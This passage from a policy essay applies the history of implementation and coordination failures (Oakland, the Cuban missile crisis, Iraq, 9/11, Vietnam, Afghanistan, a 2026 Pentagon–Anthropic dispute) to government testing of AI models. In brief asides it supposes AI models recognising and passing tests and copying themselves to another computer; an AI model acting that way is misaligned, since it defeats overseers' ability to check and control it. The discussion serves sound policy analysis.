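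Early agreement can make later offices more likely to agree, since few officials want to be the one who blocks a popular programme. Suppose the first ten clearances each have an 80% chance, and their success raises the chance to 99% for each of the other 60. The chance of getting all 70 is then about 6%. Bowen also suggested reducing the policy so that it needs fewer agreements, but this can sacrifice some of its benefits. The EDA could have avoided a lot of trouble in Oakland by dropping the training programme, but then few of the long-term unemployed would have qualified for the jobs.

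Allowing retries raises the plan's overall chance of success from almost zero to more than half, even though the calculation still treats the offices as independent. The pessimistic result therefore depends mostly on the assumption that an office's first refusal is final.

But it assumes that each new try is independent of the last. That is reasonable if an office refused because a form was incomplete or the right person was on leave, but much less so if the office has a lasting objection, as a department with opposing interests may. Perry and Uuk report that research on implementation makes a similar distinction between local capacity and will. Money and consultants can supply capacity, but will is harder to change. Suppose that 67 of the 70 offices can be persuaded in up to three tries as before, while each of the other three has a 20% chance of holding a fixed objection. The chance that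 all 70 agree falls from 57% to about 30%. A programme's managers may do better to find those three offices early than to improve their odds slightly with all the others.

These figures are not forecasts. Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, found no empirical basis for the probabilities that Pressman and Wildavsky used, and concluded that their model fits only one special case of implementation. He also suggested that success may require organisations to depend on one another, which a model of separate yes-or-no decisions leaves out. O'Toole says that Pressman and Wildavsky fitted their theory to the Oakland case afterwards. The conclusions also depend on which cases are studied. Sabatier (1986), in *Top down and Bottom up Approaches to Implementation*, wrote that most early American studies looked at a single case and reached very pessimistic conclusions, and that the next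 generation compared cases to explain why results varied. The Oakland case shows that a programme with money and goodwill can fail, but one case cannot establish how often that happens.

### A test before release, with a deadline

The same arithmetic applies to the rule that AI models must pass a government test before release. Suppose, for illustration, that setting up the rule takes 12 clearances, each with an 80% chance of being granted on any try. Congress has to pass the rule and fund it, technical agencies have to agree which abilities count as dangerous, a personnel office has to approve the testers, a security office has to approve their premises, and so on, ending with a judge declining to suspend the rule. With one try at each clearance, the rule gets through about 7% of the time. With two tries it gets through 61% of the time, and with three, 91%.

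So the rule's chances depend largely on whether managers have time to ask an office again after it refuses. Suppose each decision takes a month, whether yes or no, and each office must wait for the one before it to agree. Managers can go back to any office as often as the deadline allows.

| Months until the deadline | Chance that all 12 clearances succeed in time |
|---|---|
| 11 | 0% |
| 12 | about 7% |
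| 15 | about 65% |
| 18 | about 95% |

The offices are equally cooperative in every row. At 12 months the rule fails after a single refusal, but at 18 months it can still succeed after six.

A month per decision is also optimistic, since US rulemaking takes four years on average. Pahlka, writing about the government's own use of AI, called such a delay "a death sentence" because the technology would be out of date after four months. A testing rule has a slightly different problem, because only the content of the test goes out of date, not the duty to test. If models gain a new dangerous ability while the offices are still discussing the old ones, somebody has to rewrite the test, and the offices that approved the first version may have to approve the second. Even if an 18-month timetable has a 95% chance of producing a good test, that test could be designed for models from 18 months earlier.

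Working in parallel would help a lot. If all 12 offices could decide at the same time, with one answer a month, each would get four tries in four months, and the plan would have a 98% chance of success. Some of the work could probably be done in parallel, such as finding premises while scientists design the test. But an agency can't hire testers until Congress approves the money, and a court can't rule on a regulation until it exists.

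Calling a programme urgent also does not necessarily speed it up. The EDA set up a special task force, mainly of young staff members, to hurry the Oakland projects along. Miernyk writes that the agency's Washington staff apparently did not share the task force's sense of urgency, and that there was no evidence the task force sped anything up.

Of the offices that must carry out a plan, Congress may be the hardest to go back to after a first attempt fails. Perry and Uuk describe "policy windows", short periods when a problem, a workable proposal and a favorable political mood coincide. Their example is Bill Clinton's health reform, a priority of his 1992 campaign. The window closed when his administration failed to pass the bill. If an AI incident opens a window and the resulting bill fails, its supporters may have to wait for the next incident.

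Before a rule takes effect, developers can keep releasing models, so every slow office prolongs the period without tests. Once a law forbids release without approval, a slow office delays the developer instead. This delay is safer if the danger comes from release, but it gives companies a strong reason to press for quick approvals.

### The case for small steps

Fourteen years before the Oakland book, the political scientist Charles Lindblom described a way of making policy that does not need everything to be right the first time. *The Science of 'Muddling Through'* (Lindblom, 1959) gives the example of an official in charge of policy on inflation. The official could try to rank every value that matters, list every possible policy, from abolishing all prices to removing all public controls, and work out which one achieves the most, but this would take an enormous amount of research and calculation.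 Or the official could choose a simple goal, such as keeping prices level, and compare a few familiar policies. No theory would be precise enough to predict their results, so the official would rely on what earlier small steps had done. Officials who work this way expect to reach their goals only partly, and to repeat the process as conditions change and their predictions improve.

Small steps are also more likely to succeed because they need fewer clearances. A change that needs three clearances, each with an 80% chance of approval, has a 51% chance of success at the first attempt and an 88% chance if each office can be asked twice. According to Miernyk, the only Oakland project that Pressman and Wildavsky did not judge a failure was a relatively small health centre.

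A government could build up to a testing rule in stages. It might first require companies to report the results of their own tests, then run an official test for one ability, such as finding flaws in software, and add tests for other abilities as its staff learned the work. If the rule's threshold turned out to cover harmless models, companies would complain and officials could raise it.

Proceeding by small steps only works if mistakes are survivable and visible. An official who misjudges inflation can do a lot of damage, but prices will show the error and the economy will still be there to correct. A loss of control over AI might allow no second attempt. It might also follow a long run of passed tests, if the models recognised them as tests. Officials would have taken each pass as evidence that their last step had worked. The record of past steps, which Lindblom's official depends on, would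 also describe older and weaker models.

Even in Oakland, where success was measured in jobs, the errors were not obvious to everyone. In 1968, when the hangar was still unbuilt, the EDA's representative in the city published a book that, according to Wicker, presented the venture as a major success, including in reducing unemployment. Officials trying to find out whether an AI model has dangerous aims would have nothing as easy to count as jobs.

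## Why do departments of the same government work against each other?

Most of the offices in the Oakland programme wanted it to succeed, but departments can also want different things, or do their own work well in a way that ruins another department's. The best-known account of this in foreign policy is in Harvard political scientist Graham Allison's 1969 article and his 1971 book *Essence of Decision*. He gave three explanations of the Cuban missile crisis, each based on a different idea of what a government is.

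### Three explanations of the Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 an American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade, and the Soviet Union removed the missiles.

Allison's Model I treats a government as one rational actor that compares the ways of reaching its goals and picks the best. On this view, the United States had six options in the Cuban missile crisis: do nothing, apply diplomatic pressure, approach Fidel Castro in secret, invade Cuba, bomb the missile sites or blockade the island. Doing nothing would have made later American threats hard to believe. Bombing would have killed Russians, and the Soviet Union might have hit back in Berlin or Turkey. The United States chose the blockade because it showed that the country was serious but gave the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, time to back down.

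Model II treats a government as a set of large organisations that tend to apply their standard operating procedures to new tasks, whether or not the procedures fit. Kennedy and most of his advisers at first wanted a small, "surgical" air strike on the missiles alone. The Air Force started from an existing plan for a massive attack on Cuba, and its version would also have hit airports and storage depots. American manuals listed the missiles as "mobile", which seemed to call for widespread bombing. In the second week of the crisis, somebody checked more carefully and found that moving the missiles would take six days. By then Kennedy had already settled on the blockade, partly because the Air Force had told him it couldn't guarantee that a small strike would succeed.

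Model III is bureaucratic politics, the view that government decisions result from bargaining among officials whose departments have different interests. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, first argued that missiles in Cuba made little military difference. When he saw that President Kennedy would insist on a strong response, he took up the blockade as a fallback. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, thought a surprise air strike would be another Pearl Harbor. The day after learning of the missiles, the president flew to Connecticut for a campaign engagement. By the time he returned that evening, the advisers he trusted most, McNamara, Robert Kennedy and the presidential aide Theodore Sorensen, had all come to support the blockade. The military chiefs and the head of the CIA still wanted to bomb.

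The models predict different government responses once a president believes an AI risk analysis. Under Model I, the government adopts the policy that best fits the analysis. Under Model II, it adopts something its agencies already know how to do, so an agency that licenses exports may treat a dangerous AI model as an export problem. Under Model III, the response depends largely on who takes part in the decision and whom the president trusts.

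### Did Allison let presidents off too lightly?

The political scientist Stephen Krasner pointed out in *Are Bureaucracies Important?* (1972) that a president chooses most of the people who do the bargaining, decides which of them to listen to, and can dismiss them. Robert Kennedy took part in the Cuban missile crisis because his brother wanted him there, not because his job entitled him to. Officials did not reliably speak for their departments either. The secretary of defense, for example, was among those arguing for restraint. When John Kennedy's advisers decided to bomb an anti-aircraft site that had shot down a U-2, the president overruled them.

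Krasner also worried about democracy. If "the machine" makes the decisions, voting leaders out over them is pointless, and leaders have a ready excuse for failure. He thought writers were already excusing Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson for Vietnam in this way. He accepted that departments sometimes make policy on their own and work against each other, but said this happens only when the president isn't paying attention, and he blamed the president for that.

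That may be a fair way to assign blame, but it is less reassuring as a forecast. A president can attend closely to a two-week crisis, but nobody can attend that closely to a policy with hundreds of technical details that takes years to carry out. So even if Krasner was right about Cuba, departments would have plenty of room to act independently on AI.

Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, later criticised the models' logic, finding it hard to say what each one assumes. They suggested asking whether there is one decision-maker or several, whether they share the same goals, whether they are fully rational, and how much they know. The answers to all four can be the same for Models II and III. In one of Allison's own examples, a committee decided on 4 October 1962 to send a U-2 over western Cuba, but the successful flight came ten days later, partly because the Air Force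 and the CIA were arguing over whose pilot should go. Allison explained this by organisational routines (Model II), but bargaining (Model III) explains it just as well, so the example can't help anyone choose between the models.

Bendor and Hammond thought Model I was too simple because it leaves out uncertainty and the other side's reactions. In their inspection example, if the United States watches Cuba closely, the Soviet Union does better not to install missiles. But if there will be no missiles, close watching is wasted effort. If the United States watches casually instead, the Soviet Union does better to install them, which gives the United States reason to watch closely again. No fixed choice is stable, so each side does best to act partly at random. Even a perfectly united government can therefore look erratic, so inconsistent behaviour alone doesn't prove that its departments are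 fighting.

Officials who agree on their goals can still get in each other's way, because each sees a different part of the problem and someone has to work out who should tell whom. Better communication may solve this but do nothing about a real conflict of goals. American planning for Iraq suffered from both problems.

### Planning the occupation of Iraq

In 2002 senior civilians at the Pentagon wanted to remove Saddam Hussein and hand power to Iraqis quickly, as the United States had just done with Hamid Karzai in Afghanistan. The State Department expected Iraq's ethnic and religious groups to need more time, and proposed a US-led civil authority that would govern for several years. The National Security Council (NSC), where the president and the heads of the main departments discuss security, did not settle the disagreement that year. By late autumn the White House had made the Pentagon's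 approach official policy, but the details of who would govern remained undecided.

The State Department's most thorough work on the subject was the Future of Iraq Project. About 200 Iraqi exiles joined government and outside experts in its 14 working groups between July 2002 and April 2003. Their reports ran to more than 1,000 pages and covered many topics, including the danger of political violence and the poor state of the electricity and water systems. Many of the reports arrived too late to affect the planning. Thomas Warrick, who ran the project, briefed an NSC steering group shortly before the invasion but did not ask it to decide anything.

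Accounts differ on what the Pentagon did with this work. Jay Garner, the retired general whom the Pentagon chose to lead the reconstruction, said Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, told him to ignore the project. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2004), Garner also asked to have Warrick on his staff, and his superiors refused. Douglas Feith, the Pentagon's head of policy, called the story "untrue in all respects". In *Misconception 5*, an extract from his memoir War and Decision, he says that he encouraged his staff to take part, and that the project produced concept papers that sometimes contradicted each other. He adds that no State Department official ever presented them to the NSC as a plan.

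Feith is probably right that the project was not a plan. Ryan Crocker, a senior State Department official at the time, also felt that nobody had connected it to the real planning, and his own bosses did little to promote it. But the project's papers could still have been useful to planners, and Feith's account does not explain why Garner couldn't have Warrick on his team. A RAND study, quoted by the Center for Public Integrity, concluded that the project had raised many of the right questions and that the Pentagon largely ignored it.

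The departments also fought over who would be in charge. In October 2002 Feith proposed that the defence secretary should run everything in post-war Iraq, and General George Casey later said that the departments lost two months arguing about it. Rumsfeld told Feith to set up a planning office, then cancelled the order within days because President Bush did not want visible preparations for an occupation while diplomats were still trying to avoid a war. The planning groups therefore worked in secret, and few of them knew that the others existed. This part of the confusion fits Krasner's argument, because it resulted from the president's choice.

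In January 2003 Bush gave responsibility for postwar Iraq to the Pentagon, which set up a new office under Garner. The Pentagon sensibly wanted to avoid repeating Bosnia, where military and civilian officials had reported to different bosses. But putting one department in charge also pushed out people who had been working on the problem. Frank Miller, who led the NSC steering group, remembered Pentagon officials telling the others to stay out because they didn't need help. USAID, the US aid agency, was stunned when the NSC group it had worked with for months disappeared.

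Both departments had foreseen trouble. In October 2002 Rumsfeld and his colleagues listed 29 things that could go badly wrong, including fighting between Sunnis, Shia and Kurds. In December the secretary of state, Colin Powell, received a 12-page memo with a similar warning. Miller's steering group, which was supposed to coordinate the planning, saw neither document, so it didn't know that the departments roughly agreed on this point.

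Rumsfeld's part is unclear. Some military planners believed that he did not want them to prepare for the period after the fighting. SIGIR's *Hard Lessons Endnotes*, part of the official US history of the reconstruction, include his reply that he did not recall giving any such guidance.

### The orders of May 2003

American troops took Baghdad in April 2003, and widespread looting followed. On 6 May Bush appointed Paul Bremer, a former ambassador, to run Iraq. Bremer landed on 12 May, and within two weeks he had overturned most of what officials had agreed before the war.

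| Subject | The earlier plan | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Who governs | A quick handover to an interim Iraqi authority, which Bush approved on 10 March | Bremer took all governing powers for an undefined period |
| Members of Saddam's Baath party | Remove the most senior ones, without settling exactly who that meant | Bremer banned the top four ranks from public jobs, and dismissed any full member from the top three levels of management |
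| The army | Keep and reform most of the regular army | Bremer dissolved it |
| American troops | Cut the force to fewer than 30,000 by August | The military kept withdrawing until July |

Garner and a White House envoy were still following the earlier plan when Bremer arrived. On 28 April they had met more than 200 Iraqi leaders, who agreed to form an interim government at their next meeting, four weeks later. Bremer stopped this, and Ali Allawi, later a minister in several Iraqi governments, said many Iraqis were "completely flabbergasted".

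The order on the Baath party came from Washington, with little Iraqi involvement. It applied to universities and hospitals as well as ministries, and removed most of the people who knew how to run them. The Center for Public Integrity reports that this order and the one dissolving the army surprised many American civilian and military leaders. Powell and General Peter Pace, the second most senior military officer, later said nobody had asked their advice before Bremer dissolved the army.

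Bush later told a biographer that the policy had been to keep the army intact. Bremer responded by releasing a letter he had sent through Rumsfeld on 22 May, in which he told Bush he was about to dissolve the army. Bush had written back that Bremer had his "full support and confidence". This is close to what Krasner warned about, because Bush described the decision as something that had happened to him, though he had been told of it in writing. But Bremer issued the order the day after he sent the letter, which left the other departments no time to object.

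The troop withdrawals look more like Model II. General Tommy Franks had ordered them in April, when everyone expected a short stay. In May Bush told Bremer to take whatever time he needed, but the military kept following the old orders while Bremer warned Washington that security was getting worse. A new commander, General John Abizaid, took over on 8 July and stopped the withdrawal three days later. By then the army had sent home engineers who could have helped with rebuilding. The withdrawals could continue without anyone opposing the new policy, because the old orders stayed in force until someone cancelled them.

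By 2007, people on both sides of American politics were listing the two orders among the main mistakes of the war, according to *America's Learning Disability in Iraq* (PostGlobal, 2007) by *Foreign Policy* editor Moisés Naím. The party purge left thousands of families without an income and important agencies without staff. Critics also blame the orders for some of the violence that followed.

It is hard to say how much they contributed. War damage and looting had already cut electricity production from about 4,100 megawatts to 700 by mid-April. Bremer's defenders also argue that there was no army left to keep. By one official count, Iraq had 1.3 million soldiers and police before the invasion and fewer than 10,000 afterwards. Still, the government could have called soldiers back and paid them, as the earlier plan required. The Pentagon, which had planned and staffed for a short stay, ended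 up running something close to the long occupation that the State Department had recommended.

### The Pentagon, the NSA and Anthropic

A dispute over the AI company Anthropic divided the American government in 2026. Anthropic sold its Claude models to the Pentagon under contracts that forbade using them for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), he gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept, and the company refused on 26 February. On 3 March he formally determined that using Claude in the Pentagon's systems was a "significant supply chain risk". Three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical, and within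 180 days.

That spring Anthropic gave about 40 organisations early access to a new model, Mythos Preview, which was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company would not release it to the general public. One of the 40 was reportedly the National Security Agency (NSA), a Pentagon agency that collects electronic intelligence and protects government networks. Axios' *Scoop* cited two sources who said the NSA was using the model, one of whom said other parts of the Pentagon were too. At the same time the Pentagon was arguing in court that using Anthropic's tools endangered national security.

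The White House, meanwhile, was negotiating with Anthropic about access for other agencies. An official quoted in Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* said that every agency except the Pentagon wanted the company's products. The Energy Department, for example, worries about Chinese attacks on the electricity grid, and Mythos could help it find the grid's weak points before attackers do. The department has no use for autonomous weapons, so Anthropic's restrictions don't hinder its work.

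The courts also disagreed. Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation, based on an "empty invocation of national security". On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under the other law.

CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical commentary from a technology industry association, explains what divided the appeals judges. The law covers suppliers who might sabotage or otherwise "manipulate" a system. The majority held that a supplier can do this without a bad motive, so a company that openly enforces limits on the use of its product can count as a risk. It also said courts should defer more to the Pentagon on national security. Judge Karen Henderson,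 who dissented, thought Congress had meant hostile and deceptive acts, such as foreign spying.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. By 20 November the court had not decided whether it would. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected it to agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the exclusion that the appeals judges had upheld remained in force.

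### Was the government incoherent?

The departments may each have acted sensibly on a different task, even though the government as a whole looked incoherent. One way to tell is to ask whether a single official in charge of everything could have made all these decisions for one consistent set of reasons.

It made sense for the Pentagon and the Energy Department to follow different policies. The Pentagon has some reason to avoid a supplier that may refuse it something in a war, but the Energy Department, which protects the grid, doesn't have that worry. A single policy would have been wrong for one of them.

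The NSA's reported use of Claude is harder to explain, because the Pentagon argued that having Claude in its information systems was dangerous, and the NSA is part of the Pentagon. An official could have made an exception for the NSA, perhaps because searching software for flaws is less risky than planning an attack, but nobody has publicly given that reason. The order to remove Claude also allowed 180 days. The Pentagon declined to comment, and the reports come from anonymous sources who did not know exactly what the NSA was doing with the model.

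Other evidence suggests that the designation was partly about something besides supply chains. Axios reported that some officials saw Anthropic's leaders as "woke doomsters" and relished punishing the company, while others wanted the fight to end so they could use its tools. Judge Lin's finding of retaliation also supports this, though the appeals judges thought the Pentagon had ample support for its decision. From what is known so far, the split between the Pentagon and the civilian agencies made sense, but the split inside the Pentagon probably did not.

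Divisions within a government can keep one department's mistake from spreading to the rest. If Hegseth was wrong about Anthropic, the Energy Department could still protect the grid. But a company can also use these divisions. One official complained that Anthropic was successfully using Mythos "to find friendly ears in the government". A developer whose model failed a government safety test could likewise ask a department that badly wanted the model for help against the testers.

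### What coordinating bodies can fix

Presidents have long tried to solve this problem. Eisenhower had a Planning Board and an Operations Coordinating Board. Kennedy replaced them with Special Groups, Johnson set up a Senior Interdepartmental Group, and Nixon expanded the National Security Council. The magazine VQR notes that the purpose was the same each time. In Iraq, too, one body after another announced that it was taking charge. World Politics Review's *The New Rules* argues that the number of these bodies shows that none really did.

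Some of this work succeeded. Before the invasion, an NSC group on humanitarian problems asked the United Nations and aid organisations to name hospitals, power plants and other civilian sites, and the military checked them against an intelligence database to make a list of places not to bomb. The departments all wanted this list, and none could have made it as well alone. The group also dealt with a disagreement over whether the United Nations should keep running the programme that paid for much of Iraq's food. After several rounds of discussion, a committee of deputy department heads decided that it should.

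The same group asked for a briefing on how the military would keep order after the war, but never got one. The Pentagon said its plans for security were under control, and the group could not make it show them. The group's members never took their other disagreements to the committees above them. RAND blamed much of the confusion between the State and Defense departments on the NSC, which failed to settle their disputes. Even when a coordinating body brings a dispute to someone with the power to end it, that person still has to make a decision.

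Agreeing on hazard levels for AI models is mostly a problem of the first kind. The standards institute, the national laboratories and the health agencies know different things about what a model could do, and none of them benefits if the levels are wrong. A committee with good staff could help them a lot. It could also record which agencies use which models, so that someone would at least notice if the NSA was using a product that the Pentagon was trying to remove.

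The testers and the generals could share everything they know and still disagree about whether to hold back a model that is dangerous to release but useful to the military, because they are responsible for different things. A White House task force on AI could set out the choice clearly, but the president would have to make the decision, and then check some months later that the departments were still following the decision.

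## What do security and foreign policy failures show?

Pessimists about government can cite many American failures, such as the planning for post-war Iraq, but the five cases below went wrong at different steps between warning and result. Trusting alarming analyses more readily would help a government that ignores good warnings, hurt one that believes bad ones, and do little for one that already understands its problem.

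| Case | What officials had | What broke |
|---|---|---|
| Pearl Harbor, 1941 | Signs of an attack, mixed with signs pointing elsewhere | Nobody assembled a clear warning for decision-makers |
| 11 September 2001 | A general warning that reached the president | Nobody chose a policy for agencies at home |
| Iraqi weapons, 2002 | A confident analysis that leaders believed | The analysis was wrong |
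| Vietnam | A broadly correct diagnosis | Agencies did not carry out the policy |
| Afghanistan | Repeated reports of what was going wrong | Agencies carried out plans badly and repeated their errors |

### Pearl Harbor

On 7 December 1941, Japan launched a surprise attack on the American fleet at Pearl Harbor in Hawaii. American officials had known that Japan was about to attack somewhere, and some intercepted messages showed Japanese interest in Hawaii. In *Pearl Harbor*, a study from her years at RAND, Roberta Wohlstetter found that several agencies held parts of the evidence but nobody had put them together. Ordinary bureaucracy delayed some parts, and secrecy rules kept others from people who needed them.

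Many reports were also misleading, and Wohlstetter called these "noise". According to History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter*, they suggested attacks on Siberia, the Panama Canal or the Philippines. Earlier alarms had proved false, and American planners found it hard to believe that Japan would start a war it could not win.

A message can be weak evidence before an attack and look decisive afterwards. To use made-up numbers, suppose officials think there is a 5% chance that Japan will attack Hawaii, and then intercept a Japanese request for details of the ships in Pearl Harbor. Such a request is 80% likely if Japan plans to attack there, and 40% likely if it doesn't, because Japan collects information about many ports. The chance of an attack rises only to about 10%, since (0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.4) ≈ 0.095.

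The economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote the book's foreword, worried less about officials misreading signals than about a "poverty of expectations", the habit of watching for a few familiar dangers instead of the likely ones. In a passage quoted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018), he added that people rarely respond to a crisis until they are sure it is one, which is usually too late. He also mentioned dangers that everyone assumes somebody else is handling.

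### The warnings of 2001

Warnings did reach the president before the attacks of 11 September 2001. President Bush's daily intelligence briefings carried more than 40 articles related to Osama bin Laden between 20 January and 10 September that year, according to *The System Was Blinking Red*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's final report. On 28 June Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism coordinator, wrote that he and analysts at four agencies expected a major attack in July.

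The government did a lot abroad but very little at home. It closed its embassy in Yemen, moved the Fifth Fleet out of port in Bahrain, and worked with 20 countries to disrupt al-Qaeda cells. On 5 July Clarke met officials from the immigration, aviation, customs and other agencies, but the briefing was about threats overseas. They came away believing they could not send warnings to their own field offices. The immigration service's representative asked for a summary she could share, but never got one.

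Bush had asked several times whether any of the threats pointed to the United States. On 6 August the CIA answered with an article titled "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US". It was the 36th item that year on bin Laden or al-Qaeda, and the first about a possible attack at home. It mentioned about 70 FBI investigations, which Bush found heartening. The National Security Council held no meeting about the article.

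Schelling's remark about everyone relying on somebody else describes the summer of 2001 well. Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, understood that the FBI had told its 56 field offices to step up surveillance of suspected terrorists, but the FBI could later find no record of receiving such an instruction. John Ashcroft, the attorney general, assumed the FBI was doing what it needed to do and did not ask. Agencies that worked abroad had a "playbook" for threats of this kind, but domestic agencies had no plan and nobody told them to make one.

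Information also failed to pass between people who were trying to cooperate. The CIA knew that Khalid al-Mihdhar, an al-Qaeda member, had a US visa. On 11 June 2001, one of its analysts joined a meeting in New York where FBI agents saw photographs from a gathering Mihdhar had attended. The analyst didn't mention the visa, and later said he had no authority to answer FBI questions about CIA information. Mihdhar got a new visa on 13 June and flew to New York on 4 July. On 28 August, FBI headquarters asked its New York office to find him, but marked the request "Routine", which allowed 30 days for a reply. Fourteen days after the request, Mihdhar helped hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon.

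Leaders had believed the warning but seem to have underestimated the threat. In *Foresight-and Hindsight*, a later chapter of its report, the 9/11 Commission accepts that Presidents Clinton and Bush both saw bin Laden as a danger, but doubts that either understood how many people he might kill, or how soon. Before September 11, al-Qaeda had killed fewer than 50 Americans. Its bombings of two embassies in 1998 and of the warship USS Cole in 2000 were warning shots, yet neither president retaliated for the Cole before September 2001. A week before the attacks, Clarke complained that the government still had not decided whether al-Qaeda was a nuisance or a first-order threat, but even he asked Rice to imagine hundreds of deaths rather than thousands.

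American intelligence agencies had spent decades after Pearl Harbor developing methods to prevent surprise attacks. Analysts were supposed to imagine how an enemy might attack, work out what signs would come first, look for them, and prepare defences. The 9/11 Commission concluded that these methods "did not fail; instead, they were not really tried". Nobody at the CIA's Counterterrorist Center had analysed how terrorists might use an aircraft as a weapon. Anyone who did would soon have seen that the terrorists would need a pilot willing to die, and so that flight training was a sign to look for. In late August 2001 CIA leaders heard about an arrest at a Minnesota flight school under the heading "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly", but it had no effect on the warnings they gave.

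The same problem could arise with reports of AI incidents. A developer might correctly report that a model had copied part of itself to another computer, and officials might file the report without acting on it because nobody had decided beforehand what such an event would mean.

The government had done much better twenty months earlier. In December 1999 Jordan arrested 16 al-Qaeda members who were planning bombings, and a US customs agent caught Ahmed Ressam bringing explosives across the Canadian border. The FBI, which normally shared almost nothing, shared information freely, and some of it reached local police and airport managers. The 9/11 Commission attributes this partly to existing worry about computer failures at the new year, and at least as much to everyone knowing about Ressam from the news. In the summer of 2001, by contrast, most of the threat reporting was secret. This is some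 evidence that a visible warning shot can make a government act, but the alert lasted only weeks, and officials relaxed once the new year had passed.

### The Iraqi weapons estimate

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies stated in a national estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Decision-makers received the warning and believed it. The United States invaded in March 2003 and found no stockpiles. A government more willing to act on expert analysis would have done worse here, perhaps by invading sooner.

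A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reported in 2005 that US intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgments about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. It blamed a lack of good information, analysts who relied too heavily on their assumptions, and a failure to tell policymakers how weak the evidence was. Much of the case on biological weapons came from a single Iraqi defector, codenamed Curveball, who had made up his story. The commission found no sign that political pressure had changed the analysts' conclusions.

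The political scientist Robert Jervis thought the estimate was reasonable but wrong. Saddam Hussein had owned and used chemical weapons and had obstructed inspectors, so it was natural to think he was still hiding something. Econlib (2015) quotes a discussion of Jervis's view from *Superforecasting*, a book co-written by the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock. Jervis found errors that the agencies could have corrected, but thought correcting them would have made the estimate less certain without reversing it. Tetlock considers this a devastating criticism. The estimate said flatly that "Baghdad has" such weapons, and some members of Congress might have voted differently if it had put the chance at 60% or 70%.

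A reader of the post disagreed, arguing that people sensibly buy insurance against things that will probably never happen. Who is right depends on the stakes. An action that removes a danger is justified if the danger's probability is greater than the harm the action would do divided by the harm the danger would do. A 65% chance that the weapons exist is not enough to justify a war that would do 80% as much damage as the weapons might, but a 15% chance is enough if the war would do only a tenth as much. Another reader pointed out that the government could have waited while UN inspectors looked for more evidence, though waiting had drawbacks.

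AI risk analyses often concern harms so large that even a small probability seems to justify drastic action. This makes overconfidence harder to notice, because an analyst who puts the probability at 90% and one who puts it at 20% may recommend the same action. The closest AI equivalent to the 2002 estimate might be a report that a rival country is months away from a dangerous system. The evidence would be secret, the rival might be bluffing, and waiting for more information would seem reckless.

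Some experts were right about part of the intelligence on Iraq. The CIA thought that Iraq wanted certain aluminium tubes for centrifuges, which enrich uranium, but the Energy Department's centrifuge specialists thought the tubes were poorly suited to that purpose. Because the experts disagreed, the president could not have worked out who was right just by trusting experts more.

### Vietnam

Robert Komer ran the American side of pacification in Vietnam, an effort to protect villagers and win their support for the South Vietnamese government. In *Bureaucracy Does Its Thing*, a RAND study for a Pentagon research agency, Komer (1972) asked why the United States had achieved so little with almost 550,000 troops at the peak and more than $150 billion.

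He did not think ignorance was the main reason. As early as 1961, President Kennedy had read a report arguing that Vietnam was essentially a guerrilla war and that it was going very badly. British advisers who had defeated an insurgency in Malaya spent four years advising in Saigon. Official policy had included counterinsurgency ideas since 1955. General Maxwell Taylor, a former ambassador to Saigon, said that it was never hard to decide what to do in Vietnam but "almost impossible to get it done".

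Komer's explanation is close to Allison's Model II. The Army had trained and equipped itself to fight the Russians in central Europe, so it fought that kind of war in Vietnam. The Air Force and Navy flew expensive Phantom jets instead of propeller planes partly because doing so got them more Phantoms. Pacification was "everybody's business and nobody's", and no large agency argued for it. In fiscal 1968 the United States and South Vietnam spent almost $14 billion on bombing and offensive operations, and only $850 million on pacification, repairing war damage and development.

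The agencies also learned little during the Vietnam War. Most soldiers stayed for 12 months, and most combat commanders held their posts for only six. John Vann, an American adviser, said the United States had "one year's experience twelve times over". Pentagon officials tried to lengthen the tours in 1961, but the Army objected that this would be unfair to the men. The objection was reasonable, but nobody was responsible for preventing the unintended damage that short tours did to the war effort.

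Komer was not a neutral judge, because he had an obvious reason to think that his own programme would have worked if it had started earlier and been bigger. The American Interest (2006) recalls that he "bubbled with optimism" as a spokesman for the war. He admitted that it is hard to be objective about one's own performance, and that nobody can know whether a different strategy would have succeeded. He also thought that the weakness of the South Vietnamese government may have been the biggest obstacle, and better management in Washington might not have fixed that. But his figures on spending and tours are good evidence that agencies did not carry out the stated policy, whether or not it would have won the war.

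### Afghanistan

The fullest account of the US effort in Afghanistan is *What We Need to Learn* (2021), by the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), an independent office that Congress created to oversee reconstruction spending. Over 20 years the United States spent $145 billion on rebuilding the country, and the Pentagon spent another $837 billion on fighting. Child mortality fell and literacy rose. But the Taliban were taking over the country when the report came out in August 2021.

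The United States kept expanding its goals in Afghanistan, from destroying al-Qaeda to defeating the Taliban and then to ridding the Afghan government of corruption. CBS News' *20-year U.S. effort in Afghanistan "marked by many failures"* (2021) reports that the first draft of the 2009 military strategy didn't mention al-Qaeda at all. An official who helped design the Afghan army recalled that American troops were at first expected to leave by 2004. Because departure always seemed close, planners preferred projects that showed quick results, and the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR) describes the result as 20 one-year efforts instead of one 20-year effort.

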